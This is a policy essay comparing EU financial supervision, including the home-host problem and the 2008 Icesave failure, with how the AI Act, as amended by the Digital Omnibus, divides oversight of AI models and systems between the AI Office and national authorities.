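# Lessons from European financial supervision for the oversight of general-purpose AI

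## How the EU supervises banks, markets and AI

In the European Union, national authorities supervise most banks, insurers and investment firms. European bodies draft much of the detailed rulebook, press national authorities to apply it consistently, and supervise some firms themselves, especially the largest banks. The EU has divided the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) along similar lines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the most versatile AI models. National authorities check most of the products that companies build with AI, and sectoral supervisors, such as those for banking, keep part of the work. Financial supervision is much older, and the EU has rebuilt parts of it after several public failures. AI oversight is too new to show from its own experience when dividing supervision between European, national and sectoral bodies works, but the financial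 record offers some evidence.

### Rules, supervision and borders

Supervising firms is a different job from making rules for them. The *de Larosière report*, which a group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2009 after the financial crisis, gives the standard definitions. Regulation is the set of rules and standards that govern financial firms, and supervision is the oversight that ensures firms apply them properly. A rule might require a bank to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to its risky loans. A supervisor reads the bank's figures, asks its managers why they counted a doubtful loan as safe, and orders the bank to hold more capital if their answer is poor. English speakers often use "banking regulation" for both jobs, as Angeloni (2015) remarked in a speech on European bank supervision. The difference matters in the EU because legislators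 can pass one rule for all 27 countries and still leave each country's authority to interpret it differently.

Most of the supervision in the financial cases is prudential. A prudential supervisor checks that a firm is sound enough to meet its obligations, for example that an insurer could pay its customers' claims after a bad flood.

Supervision is harder across borders because a firm licensed in one member state has the right, known as the passport, to operate in all the others. A bank licensed in Sweden can open a branch in Warsaw without applying for a Polish licence. The Swedish authority is then the home supervisor and the Polish authority the host supervisor, and the host relies heavily on the home supervisor's judgement of whether the bank is sound. If the Swedish authority judges badly, savers and borrowers in Poland suffer part of the damage, even though that authority's mandate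 and budget are Swedish.

*The Financial Trilemma* (Schoenmaker, 2011) presents a simple model of this problem. Rescuing a failing bank costs C and brings benefits B to Europe as a whole, so the rescue is worthwhile whenever B is larger than C. But if governments have to improvise a deal during a crisis, each counts only the benefits on its own territory, and in most cases nobody pays unless the home country is willing to pay for everything. If the home country receives a share h of the benefits, it will pay only when hB is larger than C. For example, if the benefits are 100 and the cost is 60, a home country with 80% of the benefits receives 80 and rescues the bank. A home country with 53% receives only 53, so it refuses, and Europe forgoes a net benefit of 40.

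In Schoenmaker's data on the world's 60 largest banks in 2005, the European banks had on average 53% of their business at home and 47% abroad. The share abroad was 22% for American banks and 14% for banks from Asia and the Pacific. The share of business is only a proxy for the share of the benefits, which nobody can measure directly. Schoenmaker concluded that a country can have any two of financial stability, cross-border integration and national control of financial policy, but not all three.

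The model covers only rescues, but the same reasoning applies to any money or effort that a national authority spends for the benefit of people abroad, including on careful supervision. In a later survey for the Commission, *Post-Crisis Reversal in Banking and Insurance Integration*, Schoenmaker (2013) explained the behaviour of governments, central banks and supervisors in the crisis in the same way, arguing that they answered to national parliaments and cared only about a failing bank's effect on the domestic system. To address this problem, countries can either bring the business back within their borders, by making foreign banks set up separate local companies that the host country supervises, or move powers up to the European level. The EU has mostly done the latter, in stages.

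### The European System of Financial Supervision

The system set up after the crisis started work on 1 January 2011. The European Parliament's *European System of Financial Supervision* describes it as a combination of national supervisors, three EU agencies and a board that monitors the financial system as a whole. The three agencies, known as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

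National supervisors still deal with most firms from day to day. The ESAs work mainly with those supervisors, although ESMA also supervises credit rating agencies directly. The ESAs draft technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as law, and issue guidelines. They also have certain powers when a national authority breaches EU law, when two authorities disagree, or in an emergency. Their ongoing task is supervisory convergence, which means getting national authorities to apply EU rules in the same way, so that a loan considered risky in Dublin is also considered risky in Athens. They mostly use mild methods, such as having authorities review one another's work. The European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* also lists published answers to questions about EU law among the important tools.

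The ESAs' power is limited in two ways. In each agency, a Board of Supervisors made up largely of the heads of the national authorities makes the main decisions, so the people who decide whether a national authority has done its job are mostly its peers. ESA instructions are also not allowed to affect a member state's budget, according to the Dutch central bank's *European financial supervision*.

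The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks across the whole financial system. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time can miss a risk they share, for example when each bank looks safe on its own but all of them lend against the same rising house prices. Specialists call the oversight of such shared risks macro-prudential.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks since 4 November 2014, in a joint system with national authorities that covers the euro area and any other member state that chooses to join, as Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, explains in *Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM)*.

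### The AI Act and its authorities

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to both general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and AI systems. A GPAI model, such as a large language model from OpenAI, Google or Mistral, can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the product or service that people use. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

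Article 3 of the Act also separates companies by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and a supermarket chain uses the tool to sort job applications, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Each has its own duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model and the system remain separate regulatory objects even when one product contains both.

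The AI Office supervises GPAI models and, since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, a wider set of the systems that companies build on their own models. It has no separate legal personality and is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) points to coordination and policy coherence as the main reasons for placing it there. The ESAs, by contrast, are agencies with legal personality and a duty to act independently. The EU could have created such an agency for AI too. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared a unit inside the Commission, an agency at arm's length and a mixture of the two, and considered the mixture the most robust.

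National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can order corrections and withdrawals and impose fines. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, advises on applying the Act consistently. It looks a little like an ESA's Board of Supervisors, but its tasks are advice and coordination, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

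Much of this structure was set up late. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), cites the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the main duties on high-risk systems. These systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and those in products such as medical devices. The duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so national authorities have no record yet of enforcing most of the rules they will be responsible for.

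### Checking products and watching firms

The AI Act draws on product safety law rather than bank supervision, so the EU regulates an AI recruitment tool in roughly the way it regulates a lift. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety. The Act's market surveillance authorities also come from product law.

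The provider of a high-risk system first works through the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It must then show that the system meets them, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act; Nannini and colleagues note that only biometric systems on that list need an outside assessor. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and sells the system. It must keep collecting information on how the system performs after the sale. The authority gets involved mostly after the sale too, when it can ask for documents, test the system and order the provider to fix or withdraw it.

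A bank needs a licence to open, and it remains under supervision afterwards. The ECB describes a continuing cycle in which policies and methods guide daily supervision, and lessons from daily supervision change the methods. Supervision also covers the firm itself. The powers listed in the ECB's *Banking supervision explained* include assessing who may buy a large stake in a bank and charging a bank a penalty for each day it fails to meet a requirement, for up to six months.

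The difference is clearest when a problem develops slowly. If a bank's lending standards slip over two years, its supervisor receives regular figures, has staff who know the bank, and can demand more capital before anyone has lost money. If the recruitment tool becomes less fair after an update to its underlying model, no authority receives regular figures about it. The provider has a duty to notice the problem, but the market surveillance authority may learn of it from a complaint or a newspaper, and its remedies apply to the tool rather than to the company's management.

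While legislators were still negotiating the Act, critics pointed out that AI, unlike a lift, changes after sale. *Will the EU AI Act work*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, replies that the EU can update most of the Act's annexes and thresholds. That helps the rules keep up with technology, but it does not enable anyone to watch a provider between updates. As a partial remedy, the Act requires a new assessment when a change that the provider did not plan for at the first assessment affects the system's compliance or purpose. But somebody has to detect the change, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement) cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

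The product approach is still reasonable, since most AI systems pose little risk and a national authority could not keep a team of examiners on every company that sells software. The rules for the most capable GPAI models are much closer to continuous supervision, though they don't require a licence at the start. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce wide-scale risks, and report serious incidents, and they answer to a single supervisor, the Commission. Lessons from banking should therefore transfer more easily to the AI Office's work on these models than to a national authority's oversight of thousands of products.

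### How divided supervision fails

Financial and AI supervision can both fail because of weak incentives, gaps in mandate, blocked information, missing expertise or slow decisions. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. More staff will not help an authority that has no reason to act, and moving a power to the EU level achieves little if EU supervisors have no engineers.

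An authority has little incentive to act when it bears the cost and foreigners receive the benefit, as in Schoenmaker's model. It has even less if strict supervision might drive business away. The de Larosière report found that competition among financial centres had made national regulators reluctant to act alone, and a country that hopes to attract AI companies could be reluctant for the same reason.

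A gap in mandate exists when a risk falls outside every authority's remit, even if each authority does its job. Before 2011, EU supervision focused on individual firms and gave too little attention to risks that many firms shared. In AI, harm may come from how a model and a product interact, while one authority is responsible for the model and another for the product.

Reluctance and legal limits can both keep supervisors from sharing or using information. According to the de Larosière report, national supervisors were too often unwilling during the crisis to discuss the weaknesses of their own banks frankly and early. Legal limits can affect AI supervision. When an AI system forms part of a very large online platform, both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply to it. Under recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus, officials who obtain information under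 one of these laws may use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

The expertise for AI oversight is hard to secure because it must cover both the technology and the industries that use it. Novelli and colleagues expect a new AI agency to attract technical specialists but to lack knowledge of particular industries. Banking authorities have long experience of testing the models that banks use, but they might interpret too narrowly a law that covers every industry. The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it does so in a recital, which explains the law and is not binding by itself.

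Supervisors can decide too late even when they are competent and willing to act. During the financial crisis, the committees of national supervisors that preceded the European Supervisory Authorities could not agree on a common response to short-selling (bets that a share price will fall), because they had no legal power to decide anything. The AI Office has such powers, but when a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the Office supervises, it may take up to four months to say whether it will.

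## Who oversees which AI system under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the choice of supervisor depends on whether a problem lies in the model or the system, who developed each, and what the system is for. National authorities supervise AI systems by default, but the AI Office alone supervises many systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI systems inside the largest online platforms. This division dates from a few months ago, when the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the central paragraph of Article 75 and added Articles 75a to 75d on the Office's powers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new articles beside the unchanged parts of the Act.

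### GPAI models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on GPAI models, and the Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a fault in a model cannot investigate the model, but it can ask the Commission to do so if the authority needs the investigation for its own tasks.

The Commission can start by requesting documents. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (one large enough to matter across the EU), the Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code. The Commission can then request that the provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that fails to comply, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine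 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A formal alert to the Office from a scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation, as can a complaint about a provider from a company that builds products on its model.

Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

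### AI systems under national authorities

Under Article 74, the market surveillance authorities of the member states oversee AI systems. Each country must have at least one such authority and may divide the work among several. If a high-risk system is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a toy or a medical device, the authority that already checks that product oversees the system by default.

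Under Article 74(6), when a financial institution sells or uses a high-risk AI system, its national financial supervisor acts as the market surveillance authority, but only to the extent that the system is directly connected with financial services. A bank's financial supervisor therefore oversees its credit-scoring system but not its recruitment tool, which falls to whichever authority covers recruitment, because hiring staff is not a financial service. Article 74(7) lets a member state choose a different authority for financial AI and covers passing information to the ECB.

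National authorities have strong powers over high-risk systems. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. Authorities can also demand the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have exhausted other tests. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, argues that this power is excessive in most cases, because the code may be enormous, change continuously and be too difficult for most of the authorities to interpret. The third reason seems the most important, and it concerns the authorities' expertise more than the power itself.

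### AI systems under the AI Office

The 2024 version of Article 75 let the AI Office monitor a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying GPAI model. The new version covers more systems and makes the Office exclusively competent, so a national authority can no longer act against the provider.

The Office is now exclusively competent for a system built on a GPAI model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. In EU competition law an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. If one Google subsidiary trains a model and another sells an assistant based on it, the assistant belongs to the Office. The law makes these exceptions:

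- systems related to products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, machinery and cars
- systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the electricity supply
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
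- systems for the administration of justice under point 8 of Annex III, for example one that helps a judge research the law (systems meant to influence elections, which point 8 also covers, stay with the Office).

The Office is also exclusively competent for any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever developed the model. A platform or search engine is very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The exceptions don't apply here, because the legislators attached them only to the rule on companies that build on their own models. On the wording, an AI feature that counts as a medical device would stay with national authorities if its developer sold it separately, but would move to the Office if the developer built it into a very large platform. That fits badly with recital 31 of the Omnibus,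 which gives specific sectoral supervision as a reason for leaving some systems to national authorities.

In both cases, the Office's exclusive competence covers the provider. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking, and all other deployers remain under national supervision. According to Recital 31, systems that EU institutions use or put on the market remain under the supervision of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how those institutions handle personal data.

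The exception for financial institutions covers only systems that the institutions themselves *provide*. If a bank builds a system on another company's model, the Office wouldn't supervise that system even without the exception. The exception therefore matters only for a financial group that develops its own GPAI model. If an AI company sells banks a credit-scoring product based on its own model, the Office supervises the AI company, and the financial supervisor is responsible only for the bank, as deployer.

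The reference to Article 74(6) also causes a problem, because that paragraph concerns only financial institutions. If the condition is read literally, a police or border system could never meet it, so the exception for those authorities would never apply. The legislators presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, but a court may have to confirm this.

A supervisor responsible for both the model and the system can trace a fault from one to the other without asking anyone's permission. But this helps only when one company makes both. Suppose two companies sell nearly identical tutoring assistants, one built on the company's own model and the other on a model rented from another developer. The Office supervises the first assistant and a national authority the second. If that developer then buys the second company, supervision of its assistant moves to the Office,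 although the product hasn't changed. Ownership is easy to check, which is useful in a rule that assigns supervisors, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

### Inspections, commitments and fines

The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it oversees, and Articles 75a to 75d set out how it may use those powers.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers with false or misleading information. It must answer a formal decision. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain how the system works and keep the relevant data.

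The Office's inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files while the inspection lasts. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether it is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. These rights of entry cover premises in the EU, but many of the leading AI companies do their research in the United States. For those companies, visits will probably matter less than remote inspections, which the article also allows, and orders to give access to a system.

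A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the Office accepts them, it makes them legally binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information from the company. If the Office thinks the commitments would not work, it has to reject them and give reasons.

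Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, and may then adopt a non-compliance decision with a fine. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits, 3% or €15 million for other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure applies, except for small and some medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice and €600 million for most other breaches. To make a company obey an order, the Office can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company.

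The company can see the Office's file under negotiated terms, but not the Office's correspondence with national authorities. The Commission has since drafted more detailed rules for these proceedings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, responded to the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### How a national authority asks the AI Office to act

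If the Portuguese authority receives complaints about a chatbot that only the AI Office may supervise, Article 75(2a) lets it ask the Office to assess the matter, provided it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and explain the suspicion. It goes through Portugal's single point of contact, the authority that represents the country in such matters.

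The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it does use them, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point. It must notify the Portuguese authority before it bans the chatbot from the Portuguese market or withdraws it.

The four-month limit applies only to the first reply. The new articles set no deadline for the investigation that follows, apart from a five-year limitation period on the Office's power to act. Portugal also has no further step available under them if the Office declines. In the meantime, the Portuguese authority can deal with local companies that deploy the chatbot, but it can't order the provider to fix it.

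Article 75a seems to contain a second route, which lets a national authority send a request whenever it "has reason to suspect" non-compliance. This threshold is lower, and the passage mentions neither the contact point nor the four months. The legislators may have meant both passages to describe the same procedure. If they did not, an authority with only weak evidence can write to the Office but has no right to a prompt answer.

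Incident reporting also differs for systems under the AI Office. The provider of an ordinary high-risk system reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. For a system under the AI Office, the provider reports to the Office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a provider in Ireland injures somebody in Greece, Article 75 requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Greek one. Host supervisors in banking face a similar problem. The Office may also tell the Greek authority, and it would be sensible to do so, but a duty to inform the country where the harm occurred would have added little work.

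### Four versions of an AI tool

The table shows how these rules apply to a chatbot from Mistral, a French AI company, and to two tools that software firms built on other companies' models.

| Case | Model | System and its provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral offers a chatbot based on its own model | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, if Mistral itself uses the chatbot in its work |
| An unrelated hotel chain uses the same chatbot to answer guests | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
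| A software firm builds a hospital tool on another company's model | AI Office | National authority, normally the one for medical devices | National authority, normally the same one |
| A software firm builds a pricing tool on another company's model for an insurer | AI Office | A national authority, but the Act leaves open which | National insurance supervisor |

Mistral's own chatbot is the simplest case. People who use it privately are not deployers under the Act, so the Office is often the only supervisor. The doubtful cases concern ownership. Microsoft, for example, owns a large minority stake in OpenAI and has built assistants on OpenAI's models. The two companies probably count as separate undertakings, in which case national authorities supervise those assistants while the Office supervises ChatGPT. But the Office would still supervise an assistant that forms part of Bing, because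 the Commission has designated Bing as a very large search engine.

If a hotel chain's chatbot gives guests from some countries worse offers, the cause could be Mistral's model, the way Mistral set up the chatbot, or the hotel chain's own instructions. The national authority can examine only the hotel chain, and has to convince the AI Office to examine the model and Mistral's setup.

If the hotel chain starts using the chatbot to sort job applications, it turns a general tool into a high-risk system, and Article 25 of the Act then treats the chain as that system's provider. The model and the system now come from different companies, so oversight of the system moves to a national authority. Mistral would have to give the hotel chain documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many providers will presumably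 put such a ban in their terms. National authorities that suspect this kind of general-purpose system of breaking the rules must cooperate with the Office on evaluating it, so in practice both would be involved for a while.

It is less clear who oversees the chatbot if the hotel chain merely puts its own name on it. A company that has a system developed for it can count as the provider, which might put the system under a national authority. But under Article 75, oversight depends on who *developed* the model and the system, and Mistral developed both.

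**The hospital tool.** Suppose the tool reads patients' notes and suggests whom to treat first in an emergency department. It is probably a medical device, so the authority for medical devices supervises it. Because of the exception for products, that authority would supervise it even if the model's developer had also built the tool. If the tool only drafted discharge letters, it would probably not be a device, and a different national authority might be responsible. Somebody therefore has to classify the tool before anyone knows who supervises it.

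Oversight is harder when the tool makes dangerous suggestions because of a fault in the model. The device authority can order the software firm to withdraw the tool, but it has no power over the model. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model and still can't finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. The Office therefore decides which facts about the model matter to the hospital's case, even though it does not know the hospital. The Act also requires the model's developer and the software firm to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs. A good contract would make many requests to the Office unnecessary, but a small software firm may have little bargaining power against a large AI company.

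The Act counts an insurer's pricing tool as high-risk only if it prices life or health insurance. Article 74(6) therefore doesn't apply to a tool that prices car insurance, although the insurance supervisor can still examine it under insurance law.

When a health insurer uses an AI tool made by a software firm, the insurance supervisor clearly oversees the insurer's use of the tool, but it is unclear who oversees the software firm. Article 74(6) covers high-risk systems that financial institutions use, which could mean that the insurance supervisor is responsible for the whole system, including the firm that made it. But the article covers these systems only "in so far as" their sale or use has a direct connection with financial services, which could mean that the insurance supervisor oversees only the insurer's use and the general authority oversees the software firm. The first reading avoids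 having two authorities judge the same tool, but it puts insurance supervisors in charge of software companies that they have never licensed. If the insurer had built the tool itself, the insurance supervisor would oversee the insurer as both provider and deployer.

The answer could change again if the software firm retrained the model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a GPAI model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new model. The firm would then have developed both the model and the system, so the Office could become exclusively competent for the tool. The insurance supervisor could not rely on the exception for financial institutions, because the software firm isn't one.

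### When countries disagree

A company that sells an AI system under national supervision has no single home supervisor. The authority of any country where the system is on the market can evaluate it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does not, the authority can ban the system from its own market and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. If somebody objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, and its decision binds every member state. For prohibited practices, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. For some products, such as medical devices, the procedures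 in the law governing that product can replace these.

CMS hopes that the Commission's part in this, known as the Union safeguard procedure, will solve most consistency problems. It should help when one authority is stricter than the others. But the procedure starts only when an authority has restricted a system, so it doesn't help when every authority interprets its duties too loosely or waits for another to go first. One country's investigation can protect people in all 27, but that country alone pays for the staff. Schoenmaker's model of bank rescues has the same weak incentive. In banking, however, a host country depends on one particular home supervisor, while any of the 27 authorities can step in on an AI system.

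The AI Board has no power to settle a dispute or tell a national authority what to do. It can issue recommendations and opinions, help national authorities align their practices, and support joint investigations if the authorities concerned agree. It also advises on the scientific panel's alerts about models, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that help companies comply. One of the national representatives chairs the Board, while the AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote.

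Under the one-stop shop in EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation of cross-border cases. The other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision, and if they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national authorities, makes a binding decision. A company thus deals with one authority, but everybody else depends on how quickly that authority works. In May 2018 the privacy group noyb brought complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled them because Meta has its European headquarters there. It announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, after the Board had overruled part of its draft. As Marcelin mentions, the EU has since adopted new procedural rules for cross-border cases.

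The AI Act avoids this bottleneck for systems under national supervision, since no authority has to wait for a lead authority. For chatbots like Mistral's, however, the AI Office is in effect a one-stop shop for the whole EU. It has an advantage over a lead authority in a small country, because its mandate covers everyone these chatbots might harm. But if it lacks staff, its cases will be slow too, and no national authority can take them over.

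### Which authorities exist so far

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. In spring 2026, 3 of the 8 countries with an entry in the European Commission's list of single points of contact, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, were still waiting for a final national decision. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name an authority.

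In the latest overall count, dated 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that 9 countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. Another 12 had named one of the two or had announced or drafted plans. These included France and Germany, each with a bill that had not yet become law. The remaining 6 (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated no authority. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had named contact points according to the Institute but were not on the Commission's list in the spring, so the true number of contact points was probably somewhat higher than 8, though well short of 27.

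A country without a contact point cannot make a formal request to the AI Office under Article 75(2a), because the request has to go through that contact point. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, ask the market surveillance authority for documents about AI systems. All 27 countries have named these bodies, 208 in total by CMS's count, but in a country with no market surveillance authority they have nobody to ask under the AI Act. They keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

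CMS describes market surveillance very differently. It counts around 2,000 authorities across the EU and states that the member states complied with their duty to notify them. This seems to be because CMS relied on the Commission's lists of product safety authorities, which cover 38 product categories. Its examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many such bodies could become responsible for AI under Article 74 if a product in their field contains a high-risk system. The figure is thus a rough upper estimate of how many authorities may one day have to interpret the Act, and does not show how many have staff who understand AI. CMS expects different interpretations to coexist for at least the first years, which is hard to dispute.

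The authorities can already enforce the Act's prohibitions, which have included AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026. They can also enforce the transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. The postponed duties on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and the pricing of health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

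A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A system that the provider intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. An insurer that buys a pricing tool in November 2027 and never updates it could keep using it without the rules ever applying.

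## The 2008 failures of Landsbanki and Fortis

Two cross-border banking groups failed within ten days of each other in the autumn of 2008, and their failures shaped the EU's later reforms. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands under Icelandic supervision. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, had large banks in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The three governments rescued it together and split it up a few days later.

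### Icesave

Iceland is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Landsbanki therefore had the same passport as an EU bank. It could take deposits abroad through a branch, which is legally part of the bank, or through a subsidiary, a separate company with a local licence and supervisor.

Landsbanki chose to run Icesave, the online savings accounts it launched in October 2006, through a London branch rather than a subsidiary. According to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of an inquiry for the Icelandic parliament, the bank wanted to be free to use the deposits elsewhere in the group. British rules would have restricted such transfers from a subsidiary. Icesave paid some of the highest interest rates in Britain, and its deposits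 there grew from £775 million at the end of 2006 to £4.9 billion in January 2008.

Because Icesave was a branch, Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was responsible for judging whether Landsbanki was sound, and an Icelandic fund guaranteed about the first €20,000 of each customer's savings. Icelandic law required the fund to hold assets worth just 1% of the deposits it guaranteed, and a country of about 300,000 people could not cover the rest. By mid-2007 the London branch held £5.5 billion in deposits of all kinds, while the Central Bank of Iceland had foreign currency reserves of £1.2 billion. British savers would want pounds, and the central bank could create only krónur.

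The Special Investigation Commission found no sign that any Icelandic authority had assessed these risks while Icesave was growing. The British media and Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, reacted sooner. Kaupthing first offered its British online accounts through a branch, but soon moved them to a British subsidiary because the media were asking whether Iceland's guarantee fund could pay.

### What the British and Dutch supervisors could do

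Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had to rely on the FME's view of Landsbanki's soundness. As host supervisor, it could only check whether the branch had enough ready cash to meet withdrawals (its liquidity) and intervene in how the branch treated customers. It had waived even the liquidity checks until 2011, leaving them to the bank's head office and the FME.

Between February and April 2008, worried savers withdrew almost £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of the total. The FSA told Landsbanki in March that it wanted to end the waiver, and discussed moving the accounts to a British subsidiary. Landsbanki agreed in early April to aim for this, but when the withdrawals slowed, it told the FSA that the move was a medium- or longer-term plan. At the end of May the FSA cancelled the waiver and required a cash reserve at the Bank of England worth 5% of instant-access savings, but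 still allowed the branch to send money to Iceland.

In July the FSA pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts by the end of the year and to keep Icesave deposits below £5 billion until then. The bank refused the limit until the FSA threatened to use its formal powers. By then the move had become very difficult, because the subsidiary needed assets to match the deposits. Landsbanki would have had to transfer about a fifth of the parent bank's assets, and it feared that this would breach its loan agreements. It proposed to move the deposits first and part of the assets later, and the Icelandic business minister took this request to London in September. The Special Investigation Commission put the temporary shortfall at up to £2.5 billion, and noted that Britain would have borne any resulting loss.

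Landsbanki also sent the FSA legal opinions arguing that the regulator was exceeding its powers. The FSA took its own legal advice and replied that its demands concerned liquidity, which was within its remit. It therefore had to act on its doubts about the whole bank, and about the country behind it, by demanding more cash in one branch. Britain's emergency banking law let the government transfer a failing bank's deposits to another bank, but only if the failing bank was a British company, so the government could not use it for Landsbanki.

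The Dutch central bank, which also supervises banks, was in an even weaker position. Landsbanki opened Icesave in Amsterdam on 29 May 2008, after the run in Britain, and again used a branch. In August the central bank, worried about Iceland's economy and guarantee fund, told Landsbanki to stop taking more deposits, but according to an FME official, Dutch supervisors had no legal power to halt the business on those grounds. The FME wrote back that the bank was healthy and well capitalised. Dutch deposits grew from €1.2 billion in late August to €1.7 billion by 29 September.

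In its letters to London, the FME also mostly supported Landsbanki's position. Icelandic officials had agreed among themselves that the accounts should move to subsidiaries, but nobody took charge of moving them. When the Special Investigation Commission asked why, ministers and officials repeatedly said it was another authority's job. The Central Bank of Iceland could have made foreign branches less attractive by raising the reserves that banks had to hold against their deposits. In March 2008 it lowered them instead, which gave the banks more cash when they badly needed it.

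On 3 October the FSA used its formal powers to demand a much larger cash reserve, among other things. Savers withdrew £318 million over the following weekend, and the FSA told Landsbanki to send £200 million to its London branch by Monday morning. Landsbanki asked the Central Bank of Iceland for foreign currency, but the central bank had just made a large loan to Kaupthing and refused. The branch closed on the evening of 6 October, and the FME took control of Landsbanki the next day.

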